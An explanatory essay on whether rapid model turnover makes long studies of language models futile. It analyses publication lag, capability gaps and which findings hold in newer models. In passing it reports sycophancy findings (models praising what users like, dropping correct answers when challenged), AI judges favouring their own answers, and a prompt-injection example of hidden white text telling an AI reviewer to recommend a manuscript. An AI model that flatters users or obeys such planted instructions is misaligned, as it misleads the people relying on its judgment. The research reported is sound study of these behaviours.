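# Are Long Studies of AI Futile When AI Changes So Fast?

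## The argument that AI changes too fast to study

According to the futility argument, long studies of artificial intelligence (AI) are not worth doing, because developers replace the systems under study before the results arrive. The argument is mainly about research on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write from very large amounts of text. Companies release new models every few weeks or months. To study one carefully, researchers must design the study, gather test questions or volunteers, analyse the results and write a paper. The paper then usually goes through peer review, in which a journal asks other specialists to criticise it before agreeing to publish it. This can all take years. People who accept this disagree about what should change. Some want faster publishing or more modest wording, and a few think slow studies are obsolete.

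### The dispute of February 2026

On 9 February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Oxford, published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in *Nature Medicine*. In this randomised trial, the researchers assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups by chance, so that a difference between the groups would come from the help they received and not from the sort of person who chooses that help. Three groups worked through medical scenarios with a chatbot, and they did no better than the fourth, which used whatever it would normally use at home.

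Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, pointed out that the people in the trial had used only three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. The American news site Axios used his complaint as the lead example in *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, which warned that much AI research "is already out of date by the time it's published". By then, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT on to GPT-5.2. Axios' second example was a study led by a Brown University researcher on whether chatbots break ethical standards when people use them for therapy. The models in that study included GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku.

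OpenAI made the same argument as Roose. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a company spokesperson said that OpenAI had phased out the model used in the trial and that its current models answer health questions significantly better. The spokesperson cited internal company data.

Axios also asked two academics. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, said that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life", since somebody may release a system the week after publication that beats or invalidates the result. Julia Powles, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that peer-reviewed studies are needed because the only checks on AI development sit inside the companies, which leaves everyone who wants to study or regulate them at a disadvantage. The two views are compatible, since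 Finlayson was talking about how long a result lasts and Powles about who is in a position to produce one.

In July 2026, Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University criticised a survey of 95,000 American undergraduates that *Science* had published in May. The students had answered in 2024. Chatbots began to handle images and sound midway through the data collection, and after it ended they became much better at assignments that teachers believed to be AI-proof. Their article in Times Higher Education, *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026), calls the data "immediately obsolete for current teaching or policy decisions". Chan and Brownell treat the data as historical but do not call them worthless, and they ask researchers to decide whether they want to document what students did at a certain time or to influence what teachers do now.

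The bluntest practical advice came in November from the blogger Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*. Turner wants researchers to post preprints, manuscripts that anyone can read online before peer review, and suggests they might skip peer review when the results will be out of date by the first round of corrections. One of Turner's examples is a paper from April 2026 which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions, though its methods section showed that the "generative AI" was GPT-4o. Turner thought the paper was well written and its design sound, but objected that its claim was too broad.

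### The four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. Put together, their complaints come to four premises:

1. Developers replace AI models before a long study of them reaches publication.
2. Findings about a replaced model do not carry over to its successors, the later models from the same developer and product line.
3. A finding that does not carry over has too little value to justify the study.
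4. No affordable change of design solves this.

If all four premises hold for a planned study, nobody should start it, but if even one fails, that conclusion does not follow.

Premise 1 is about dates and is the hardest to dispute. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined comparisons of language models published in 2026. Of those where Gabashvili could identify a successor to the newest model compared, 97 percent came out after that successor. In the Oxford trial, for example, volunteers took part between 21 August and 14 October 2024, less than eight weeks. The journal received the manuscript in May 2025, accepted it in October and published it in February 2026, nearly sixteen months after the last volunteer had finished.

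But the release of a newer model does not settle premise 2. Gabashvili says explicitly that it shows neither that the newer model does better on the task in question nor that the original finding has become invalid. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) write in *Frontier Lag*, an audit of how far published tests trail the frontier models (the most capable ones publicly available at the time), that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". Researchers have to rerun the test to find out whether a finding carries over to a newer model. Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. Most faded or vanished within 15 months, while a minority held up and a few grew stronger. So premise 2 is true of many findings and false of others, and much of the argument depends on being able to tell them apart beforehand.

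It also matters exactly which model a study tested. A product name such as ChatGPT covers a series of model versions, and a company can change the version behind the name while a study is still running. Careful researchers therefore record the dated snapshot they used, which is a version that does not change. They also record the configuration, including the wording of the prompt, whether the model could reason at length before answering, whether it could search the web, and what other software surrounded it. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, in which such differences changed the results on certain tasks much more than a change of version did. A result can therefore fail to carry over to the same model with web search switched on. Faster publication would not prevent this, because the speed of AI development does not cause it.

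Some findings about AI seem out of date only because of how they are worded. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, compares two ways of reporting one result. The statement that GPT-4o scored 68 percent when researchers queried it in September 2024 stays true, but the next release may falsify the statement that large language models score 68 percent. Iacono uses the term "claim currency" for how far a conclusion is still supported after the models and products have changed, and distinguishes it from the age of the model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half the abstracts they audited make claims about "AI" in general. Turner made the same complaint about the exam paper, and changing one sentence could have resolved it.

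Premise 3 shifts the question from whether a finding is still true to whether it was worth producing. Ghaffarian (2026) argues in *The journal article is too static for the world it now serves* that an article can go out of date without having been weak, because it "captured a moment while the field continued to move". Whether such an article is worth two years of work depends on who needs it. A teacher setting next term's assignments has little use for the 2024 survey, but a historian of education, or anyone who later wants to measure how student behaviour changed, may have no substitute for it. The premise also leaves out the possibility that a finding goes out of date because the study was useful, for example when a developer repairs a fault that the study exposed. Finlayson told Axios that AI companies spend their time on models that respond to observed problems.

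The proposals for reform address premise 4. Turner wants preprints. Chan and Brownell want journals to speed up time-sensitive papers, and authors to state in the title or abstract when they collected their data. Ghaffarian wants scholars to be able to update a published paper. Each of these helps with part of the delay. In the Oxford case, early posting can save readers the nine months between submission and publication, but not the nearly seven months between the last volunteer and submission. Gabashvili found the same problem on a larger scale. Of the journal papers published after a successor model came out, four out of five were already behind when the journal received the manuscript, so faster peer review would not have kept them current. Another obvious remedy is to rerun the same test on a newer model, but Iacono judges that a complete rerun after every release would be costly, disruptive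 and often unnecessary. Partial reruns and designs that allow for changes in the model remain as options, so premise 4 is still open.

### A strong form and a moderate one

In its strong form, the argument is that all long studies of AI are futile. A more moderate form applies only to long studies of current capability, meaning what today's models can do and how well they do it compared with one another or with people.

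Few people defend the strong form outright. The physician Prasad comes close in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*. The paper Prasad criticizes compared the accuracy of several AI products on medical questions. Its latest tests were in February 2026, and it was published in June. Prasad writes that academic medicine is "too slow to study these products" and that the result "is useless by the time it appears". Four months is quick for a medical journal. If that delay makes a result useless, short studies are useless too, and so is almost every journal article about a commercial AI product. Prasad also objects that accuracy will matter less than speed and access to patients' records in deciding which product doctors use. That may be right, but the objection would apply even if the paper had come out the day after the tests. Chan and Brownell also combine a complaint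 about delay with one that doesn't depend on it. They fault the student survey for asking only about AI-generated text that students had handed in as their own work, which leaves out multiple-choice answers, but fresh data would have had the same gap.

The moderate form has much better support. It fits the way benchmarks are typically used, with researchers scoring one model after another on a fixed set of tasks with known answers. A benchmark score describes particular models in particular configurations, and readers mostly use it to choose among the models on sale. Iacono puts capability scores and rankings among the claims most sensitive to a new release. Findings about trust, learning or how an organisation works often change more slowly in this scheme, but they still depend on the model people were using. The scheme is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested it as a timetable, but it reasonably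 limits which findings the moderate form applies to.

The February dispute was also about this boundary. Roose and OpenAI treated the Oxford trial as a test of GPT-4o and two lesser-known models, and on that reading the moderate form applies to it in full. Bean and colleagues had set out to study what happens between a person and a chatbot. Their models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when working alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The researchers grant that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. OpenAI's reply, as The Star reports it, was about the mistakes models make, rather than how well people do when using them. Neither side had a trial of people using the newer models, so in February premise 2 was unsettled for this finding.

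### Three things called "long-term"

Arguments about "long-term research" on AI often go wrong because the phrase has three uses.

A long study is a single study that takes many months or years from design to published result. The Oxford trial is one, even though its volunteers finished in eight weeks. All four premises are relevant to such studies, and the futility argument was made only for them.

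A repeated study takes the same measurement over years, on whatever systems are current at the time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models in this way, and Gringras and Salahshoor describe its approach as treating any single benchmark result as a snapshot and the trend across models as what matters. Premise 1 doesn't undermine this kind of study, because each new release provides another data point, and last year's result becomes more useful when there is a newer one to compare it with. Such a study can still fail because of a flaw in its test, for instance if every new model passes and the scores no longer distinguish between them.

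Research on fundamentals looks for principles or mechanisms meant to hold for many AI systems, including future ones. One example is research on the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned from its training text that A is B may be unable to work backwards from B to A. Queen and Zou list it among the structural limits that have weakened in newer models but not disappeared. A researcher could spend years on why the order of the words in training matters so much. That researcher would be studying a way of training models, which can stay in use after developers withdraw any particular model. Premise 2 still applies, because a new training method might remove the effect, and the weakening so far suggests this could happen. But the question becomes whether the next models still learn in the way the theory describes.

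### What a good reply has to do

Anyone replying to the futility argument should state which premise they deny, give evidence against it, and specify which kinds of study that evidence supports. Evidence that justifies a trial with human volunteers may not justify a ranking of chatbots.

Powles partly answers the argument by denying, in effect, premise 3. Even a late result has value if the alternative is to rely on the companies' own word, and OpenAI's appeal to internal data shows why someone might worry about that. But what Powles told Axios does not explain why the outside check has to be slow, since an independent laboratory that published within a fortnight would also be a check. Bean and colleagues have a better answer. They deny premise 2 for findings about people and chatbots together, and they have some evidence, because neither benchmark scores nor conversations with simulated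 patients reliably predicted how their volunteers would do. A higher benchmark score for a newer model is therefore weak evidence that its users would do better. However, Bean and colleagues have not rerun their study with newer models.

The most common reply is that research has always been slow. Axios notes that study, writing and peer review take time in most academic fields, and that findings were partly outdated in print throughout the COVID pandemic. This is historically correct, but it meets none of the conditions for a reply. Someone who makes it grants premise 1 and doesn't challenge the other three. The harm from a delay depends on how fast the object of study changes in the meantime. A trial of a blood-pressure tablet may take six years, but pharmacists will still be selling the same tablet when it ends. The chatbot from the Oxford trial was no longer in OpenAI's product within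 weeks of publication, if not before.

As it stands, the COVID comparison supports the argument that AI changes too fast to study, because it is another case of results arriving late. Someone could turn it into a reply by identifying the pandemic findings that still held after new variants replaced the ones first studied, working out what those findings had in common, and showing that certain studies of AI share it. That would be evidence against premise 2. This reply would have to leave some studies undefended, whereas the appeal to slowness defends a two-year ranking of chatbots as well as it defends the Oxford trial.

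## How old the models are when studies of them appear

Premise 1, that developers replace AI models before a long study of them comes out, fits the dates of nearly all recent papers that test language models. But many researchers were already using old or second-tier models when they began testing.

### Counting in days

Model age is the time from the release of the newest model in a study to the study's publication. Gabashvili splits it into two parts, which add up exactly for any single article:

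model age at publication = model age when the journal receives the manuscript + time from receipt to publication

The newest model in the Oxford trial was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. The article appeared on 9 February 2026, so the model's age at publication was 637 days, or about 21 months. GPT-4o was about a year old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another nine months. Testing took up only 54 of the 637 days, since GPT-4o was 100 days old when the first volunteer started and 154 days old when the last one finished.

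Few papers give enough dates to break down the time between a model's release and when the journal received the paper. That time may include months before the researchers began working with the model, the testing and writing, and rejections by other journals.

Gabashvili's sample has 1,845 "publication events" between 2023 and 28 November 2026. Each event is one public appearance of a study, so a preprint and its later journal article count separately. Journal articles make up 88 percent of the events. The median model age at publication was 474 days, a little under sixteen months, and the middle half of the ages fell between 284 and 721 days.

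| Year | Median model age at publication (days) | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 | 97.0% |

The right-hand column covers only the events for which Gabashvili could identify a successor. The median for 2023 is low partly because a model released in late 2022 could not be very old in a 2023 paper. After 2024 the median age levelled off, but the proportion of papers whose models had been superseded kept rising, as one would expect if companies are releasing successors sooner. Researchers can therefore fall further behind even if they work as promptly as they did the year before. In 2025, a tenth of papers tested models at least 996 days old, and in 2026 that threshold reached 1,295 days, about three and a half years.

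### Why faster journals would not be enough

About a third of the journal articles state when the journal received the manuscript, and 545 of them have dates that Gabashvili could use. The median model was already 299 days old at receipt. The median time from receipt to publication was 137 days. (Medians of different quantities don't add up the way the parts of a single article do, so these two do not sum to 474.)

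For 538 of these articles, Gabashvili had the release date of the studied model's successor, and 494 of them came out after it. In 398 of those 494 cases (80.6 percent), the successor was already out when the journal received the article. If every journal had published every article on the day it arrived, only 96 more would have appeared before the successor, and the share published after it would have fallen from 92 percent of the 538 to 74 percent.

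The longest delays arise mostly before a journal receives the article. Gabashvili compared the quarter of articles whose models were oldest at publication with the quarter whose models were newest. The average model ages in the two groups differed by 719 days, and 84 percent of that gap already existed when the journals received the articles.

Individual cases in Iacono's audit show the same thing. A comparison of four models on a Turkish dentistry exam came out three days after the journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. Another team asked GPT-4o about the nature of science on 25 October 2024, revised the manuscript until November 2025 without rerunning the questions on a newer model, and published it in February 2026. Such updates seem to be rare. Only 11 of the 556 dated articles in Gabashvili's sample included a model that had come out after submission.

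Preprints get results out sooner, and they also start from newer models. The median model was 218 days old when a preprint was posted and 299 days old when a journal received a manuscript. After adjusting for the year and the source of the record, Gabashvili puts the difference at 109 days. Peer review cannot explain this, since neither group had been through it yet. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a fuller analysis that also adjusted for which model the researchers had tested. People who post preprints may work faster, or they may pick newer models.

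### Other counts

Gabashvili compares these results with those of Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026), who examined 5,343 medical publications in *Publishing at the speed of a moving target*. The median model age in those publications was 14.2 months, and newer releases were available for 94 percent of them. Gabashvili's health-related papers have the same median, although the two teams selected papers and defined successors differently. This is good evidence about medical research but weaker evidence about AI research in general, because 77 percent of Gabashvili's sample is also health-related.

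Iacono's audit covers more fields but only 40 records, which appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median model age was 281 days, much lower than Gabashvili's. Part of the reason may be that 14 of the records are preprints, which had a median of 56 days, compared with 395 for the 25 journal articles. In 35 records, at least one of the models already had a successor. Seven identified a model precisely enough for someone else to find the same version, and three clearly reran some of the evaluation on a successor. Iacono selected the records for variety, coded them alone and does not claim they are representative, so 35 of 40 is not an estimate for the field.

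The preprints in this small collection suggest that publishing quickly is not enough to keep studies current. In three preprints posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. A preprint posted two days earlier tested GPT-5.5, which was only about 80 days old, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 four days before that preprint appeared.

How much a delay matters also depends on how long people keep using a model. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 models through 108,514 papers that cite them. The study covers models used as research tools, for instance to classify documents or extract data, rather than models being tested. A language model separated background references from actual use, and classified about 22,500 papers as having used the model they cited. Trišović then measured how long each model took to reach its peak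 in yearly papers, and its "lifespan", the time it stayed above half of that peak.

With each later year of release, the time to peak fell by 27 percent and the lifespan by 23 percent. At that rate, a model released three years after another lasts less than half as long. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and models from 2023 after about a year and a half. The data end in 2025, and Trišović left out models whose use was still growing. This excludes recent models that rise slowly, which biases the recent group towards short lives. But the trend weakened only slightly when Trišović required a longer record for each model, so the cut-off is unlikely to explain all of it.

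This partly supports premise 1 and partly weakens it. A sixteen-month delay takes up a larger share of a model's working life than it did in 2020. But scientists don't all stop using a model as soon as its successor is released. If papers that use a 2023 model are most numerous when it is eighteen months old, a study of that model that appears after sixteen months still reaches many scientists who rely on it. Those papers also take time to publish, so actual use will have peaked somewhat earlier.

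### Measuring distance in capability

The number of days is a crude measure of how far behind a study is. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so by release date a test of one is as current as a test of the other. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore measured the gap in capability in their "Frontier Lag" audit.

Their ruler is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each model from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch collects results from many benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and writing. It then applies item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is at the same time. A good result on a hard benchmark therefore raises a model's score more than a good result on an easy one. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Only differences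 between models have any meaning. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor calculated:

capability gap = score of the best model publicly available on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

For example, if a researcher tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0 points) when the best model available is Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9 points), the gap is 7.9 points.

The researchers searched OpenAlex, a large index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 records. They used a language model to read the titles and abstracts and pick out papers that evaluate a named language model on an applied task, which left 18,574. Two people coded a sample by hand as a check. The researchers could calculate a gap for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap in the example. The best model available was tested in 2,174 papers.

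The gap between the models in papers and the frontier grew by an average of 4.07 points with each year of publication. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in papers were improving at roughly two thirds of its speed. The median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers from 2023 to 2.21 for papers from 2024, when GPT-4 had become the most common choice, then rose to 14.01 for papers from 2025 on.

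These figures depend on when researchers ran their tests, which most papers don't include. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of about 4,760 papers and found a test date in 18.4 percent of them. For the rest, they assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They chose 180 days because it is roughly the usual time from submission to publication, so their assumption leaves no time for analysis and writing before submission. The Oxford trial was published 483 days after its last volunteer took part. If other researchers also tested earlier than the audit assumes, the frontier was less advanced at the time, and the audit overstates the gap between it and the models they tested.

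The median gap depends heavily on the assumed test date. It is 14.84 points if testing took place on the day of publication and 3.83 if it took place a year earlier. In the 746 papers that state a test date and have a model with a score, the median is 3.52, about a third of the headline figure. A quarter of those papers have no gap, and another quarter have a gap of at least 12.63 points.

The figure of 3.52 can't be assumed to hold for all papers, because medical papers state a test date far more often than coding papers do (28 percent against 5 percent), and authors who record when they tested may also be more careful about what they test. The typical gap on the day of testing is probably between 3.5 and 10.5 points. The direction of the gap is much more certain than its size, because the gap stayed positive and kept widening under every dating assumption and on two other capability scales.

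The audit also guesses that "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5 Turbo in the 1,897 papers that name it as their main model without giving a version. If the researchers instead used the strongest model then available in ChatGPT, the overall median falls to 2.21 points. That assumption is surely too generous, since many people used the free version. Leaving out every paper with an unversioned mention gives a median of 7.49 points.

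### Older models, cheaper models and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three factors that can make a paper lag behind the best available AI: an older model, a cheaper model from the same family, and unreported settings. They do not combine these into one number, and the pace of AI affects each factor to a very different degree.

Companies usually sell a model family in several sizes, so a researcher might test GPT-4o mini when the larger GPT-4o is also available. The audit counts such a case when a stronger model in the same family was out by the test date and the two were released no more than 90 days apart. This applied to 4,014 papers, about a third of those with a gap, or a fifth if we exclude papers that don't say which version of ChatGPT they tested. The pace of AI has almost nothing to do with these cases, because the better model was already on sale. Price, access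 or habit may explain the choice, but the audit has no data on reasons.

The size of this shortfall is less certain than the number of papers. The median is 12.63 points, but a paper is only counted if a stronger sibling exists, so the median could not have been zero. In addition, 2,588 of the papers involve one pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the audit are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is a day earlier, and using it disqualifies the pair and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

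The capability gap does not reflect settings that papers leave out. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 2.2 percent of abstracts and 21.2 percent of full texts stated whether the researchers had switched this on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to the model they tested. Researchers may have run the model at full strength and forgotten to mention it, but readers can't tell. Rapid AI development has made this worse by adding settings faster than reporting habits have changed, but a sentence or two in the methods section would be enough to report the most important ones.

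Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much settings can matter by reducing a published score of 80.8 percent on a coding benchmark to 9.9 percent through nine successive downgrades. The illustration should not carry much weight, because six of the nine steps are estimates from related tests, and the three based on direct measurements also switch to an older model.

### How much of the age is the researchers' choice?

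Older models are harder to explain because pace and choice both contribute. Researchers may have started with an old model, or chosen a current one that aged before publication. In principle, the capability gap on the test date separates the two causes, because it ignores later releases. That gap reflects choice, including limits on what the researchers could afford or had permission to use. Among papers with known dates, choice accounts for a median of 3.52 points. Any further gap that opens between testing and publication, as the frontier advances, is due to pace.

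Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed for *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. For about half of them, they could calculate the age of the newest model studied. The mean age rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that increase is automatic, because a researcher who never changes models will be using models three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept to the same mix of model families as in 2023, the mean age would have reached almost 33 months. By the paper's estimate, moves to newer models cancelled 56 percent of the automatic ageing, which was not enough to keep the mean age constant.

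The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, while the median preprint tested one that was three months old. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the lag comes from which models researchers select, not from how long trials take. They found that 62 percent of the trials had evaluated a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16 percent of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

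That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Only 22 trials named a model family still under development. In the main calculation, a family counts as recent for as long as its developer keeps releasing versions, so a trial of an early GPT-4 can look almost as current as a preprint on a late one. Half of the randomised trials did not specify the version. The time a trial takes can also change which group it falls into, because researchers who began with GPT-3.5 when it was current and took two years to finish are counted among those who "selected" a discontinued model. The authors are right that nothing forces a new trial to start with an old model, but their data do not rule out that trials also fall behind because they are slow.

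Gabashvili found little evidence that more demanding work uses older models. At submission or posting, the median model age was 265.5 days for basic evaluations and 275 for complex ones. Studies with human assessors used older models than automated ones did (314.5 days against 261), but the difference was not statistically significant, and for 410 of the 688 papers Gabashvili could not tell who did the assessing. None of these audits recorded how long the research took, so they do not test premise 1 separately for long studies.

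Researchers could remove part of the lag by choosing newer models, even if they worked no faster. In one of Iacono's records, a study of what students thought of a chatbot, the researchers ran the chatbot on GPT-4o and used the newer GPT-5 only to polish their English. But some lag would remain even if researchers always chose the best model. If the frontier goes on rising by 12.5 points a year, a team that tests the best model available and publishes two years later will be about 25 points behind, more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. For a study of that length, premise 1 is true whatever the researchers do.

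A gap of 25 points would not make the study wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the papers in their audit, and they say they cannot tell for any of them whether a frontier model would have reversed the conclusion. If old models were producing many outdated failures, papers that reported AI failing at a task might be expected to have used weaker models than papers that reported success. Gringras and Salahshoor checked this and found that the papers reporting failure had used models that were stronger by 0.29 points, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The oldest case in Iacono's audit is a paper whose newest model, GPT-4, was 939 days old at publication. In that study, GPT-4 ranked students' written answers about as well as human examiners did, and later releases do not change that result for GPT-4.

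## Which findings hold for newer models

Most readers of a study want to know about the model they use now, and if premise 2 is right, a result from an older model can't help them. Cognitive scientists raised this problem early. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024), a review of how their field uses LLMs, noted that the current models might be obsolete within months and asked whether the results would be too. Most of the work was about what the models could do, and the review warned that such conclusions "might be transient anyway". Its stated aim was to start a discussion.

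In November 2026, Queen and Zou, of Stanford University, published a study testing whether 50 widely cited findings about LLMs held for 20 newer models from eight developers. The models came out between July 2024 and September 2026. They included large and small models, and both closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

### How a finding expires

For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same setup on their panel of models and measured the effect that the original paper had reported. They then fitted a trend line through the results, with the models arranged by release date, and read off the line's value for 30 September 2026. Comparing that value with the original effect gives the relative effect size:

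relative effect size = fitted effect on 30 September 2026 ÷ effect in the original paper

If newer models show the effect at its original strength, the value is 1, and if they no longer show it at all, the value is 0. Queen and Zou call a finding with a value of 0.2 or below an expired claim, meaning its effect has largely disappeared in newer models.

One of the 50 findings comes from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and searched for each cited work. They found that 55 percent of the citations were fake. The claim expires if the fitted rate falls to 11 percent, a fifth of the original. At a fitted rate of 22 percent, the relative effect size would be 0.4 and the claim would only have weakened. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fabricated citations were rare, and the claim has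 now expired.

The one-fifth cut-off is a convention, and it measures change rather than harm. If 11 percent of citations were fake, a review with 40 references would have four or five that don't exist, which no editor would accept. Turner writes that any rate above zero is too high, though the best models are now at or close to zero.

Some findings are differences between two rates, and these can expire without models getting better. One expired finding is that models failed to answer more often in Arabic than in English. That gap would close if models improved in Arabic or got worse in English. An effect can also reverse. Models used to prefer scientific abstracts written by AI to those written by people, but according to the trend line they now prefer the ones written by people.

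For each expired claim, Queen and Zou also estimated how long after publication the effect crossed the cut-off. Most of the 50 findings faded within 15 months of publication, and the median model in Gabashvili's sample was already 474 days old at publication. Adding the two periods gives about two and a half years from a model's release to the point where a typical finding about it has faded.

### What happened to the 50 findings

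| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in bases other than ten, missing facts in the middle of a long text, inventing citations |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | The reversal curse, trouble with two-hop questions, inventing names of software packages, social biases |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgment |
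| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favouring their own answers when judging, praising what the user likes, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

A two-hop question requires the model to combine two facts, such as who wrote a certain novel and where that person was born. The weakened findings also include two security problems. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a text that the model will read. For example, a writer might use white lettering in a manuscript to instruct an AI reviewer to recommend it.

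Of the 50 findings, 39 (78 percent) have expired or weakened, but 28 of the 50 (56 percent) still have more than a fifth of their original effect. Turner's subtitle, "Most claims about LLMs don't hold up a few months after publication", goes further than the data, because fewer than half of the claims have expired and 15 months is longer than "a few months".

For premise 2, the right headline depends on how the finding will be used. A company deciding whether to let a model read emails from strangers needs to know whether prompt injection still works at all, so a weakened finding is still a warning, but someone who wants to know how often it works needs a new measurement.

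### Do failures fade while preferences stay?

Queen and Zou describe the expired claims as mostly about capability failures that newer models no longer show, and the surviving ones as mostly about preferences and judgment. This suggests that researchers could expect, before starting a study, that findings about preferences will last and findings about capability failures won't. If this rule worked, they could use it to decide which studies can safely take a long time.

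The rule does badly on findings about judgment itself. Researchers often use one LLM to grade another's output, and ten of the 50 findings are about models as judges, reviewers or raters. Seven of those ten have faded, even though most of the surviving findings may be about preferences and judgment. For example, judges' preference for longer answers has weakened, and the preference for AI-written abstracts is the one that reversed. The other three (30 percent) persist or have strengthened, compared with eight of the remaining 40 findings (20 percent). In a group of ten, that difference is a single finding.

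Sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear, does not fit the pattern either. Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception no longer hold, almost the same proportion as for reasoning (five of nine), although sycophancy looks more like a preference than a lack of ability. Two of the sycophancy findings changed in opposite directions. Models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them, but their habit of praising whatever the user already likes has become stronger.

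There are also exceptions among the findings about capabilities. Models still can't reliably avoid the reversal curse, answer two-hop questions or follow instructions spread over several turns of a conversation.

A better guess might be that a fault disappears when developers can easily check for it. A computer can check a sum or a count of letters, and someone can look up a citation. It is just as easy to check whether a model drops a correct answer under pressure, but there is no agreed standard for how warmly it should praise a poem. Unlike the first rule, this explains why only one of the two sycophancy findings still holds.

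But the second rule has exceptions too. It takes seconds to check whether a software package exists, yet the finding that models invent package names has only weakened, while the finding that they invent citations has expired. A simple tally shows whether a model picks some numbers too often, and that fault has got worse. Perhaps developers haven't fixed it because few customers ask a chatbot for random numbers, since an ordinary program produces better ones. That is plausible, but it adds a second condition to the rule to explain one case. With 50 findings and a free choice of explanations, it is easy to find a rule that fits afterwards. In a proper test, researchers would sort a new set of findings by the rule before running the models.

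Until someone does that, a researcher can make a reasonable guess about extreme cases. A newly discovered failure at a simple task with a known answer probably won't last through a two-year study. The record so far doesn't support a confident forecast about whether findings on bias, judging or flattery will last.

### How far the percentages reach

Queen and Zou chose findings that other researchers cite widely, so 44 percent is not an estimate for LLM research in general. Even if they had drawn the 50 findings at random, the margin of error would run from about 30 to 58 percent. Striking failures attract both citations and attention from developers, who have a reason to fix them, and that would make the 50 expire faster than less famous findings. But many ordinary papers report exam scores for a few named products, and those scores may go out of date sooner than a finding about social bias.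 It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The panel also doesn't match premise 2 exactly, because the premise is about successors from the same developer and product line, whereas the trend lines cover eight developers. If a fault has disappeared from every successor of the model first studied but remains in several other companies' models, the finding may count as only weakened.

Trend lines can also hide models that still show a strong effect. Queen and Zou acknowledge that a claim can expire while such models remain. Suppose ten models come out at about the same time, and nine never invent a citation, but the tenth does so 55 percent of the time, as ChatGPT did in 2023. The average is 5.5 percent, which gives a relative effect size of 0.1, so the claim has expired even though people who use the tenth model still have the same problem as ChatGPT users did in 2023.

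Differences between models of similar standing can be large. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and a DeepSeek model on medical cases with added pressure of different kinds. Emotional language cut GPT-5's score on one measure from 6.53 to 3.98, a 39 percent fall and the largest of the four. In five of 40 cases with contradictory information, GPT-5 gave up a correct judgment that the other three models kept. Yet all four did equally well at recognising which cases were urgent. So a claim about how "frontier models" handle pressure could be accurate for recognising urgent cases but misleading for emotional language. The five reversals also resemble the tendency to abandon correct answers that newer models have supposedly lost, although the two tests are different and GPT-5 is no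 longer a recent model.

A fault can become rarer in newer models and still cause more trouble overall. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that a catalogue by the legal analyst Damien Charlotin had reached 1,459 legal decisions citing inaccurate content generated by AI. Before Charlotin began the catalogue a year earlier, such cases appeared two or three times a month. By May 2026 there were around five a day, roughly a sixtyfold increase. Some of the increase may come from courts and researchers looking harder, and some from lawyers using AI more, or using older and cheaper models. The count can't separate these causes. But a law firm that read only that fabricated citations had "expired" would wrongly conclude that they were no longer a problem.

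A newer model may also pass an old test without having lost the underlying fault. Turner's list of things people say about LLMs begins with the famous claim that they can't count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A developer could respond by teaching the model to count letters, or by training it on so many similar examples that it passes the familiar test. Rerunning the original test can't always show which of these happened. This is less of a worry for tests with an endless supply of new questions, such as arithmetic in unusual bases, because a model can't memorise them all, than for tests with a fixed set of published questions.

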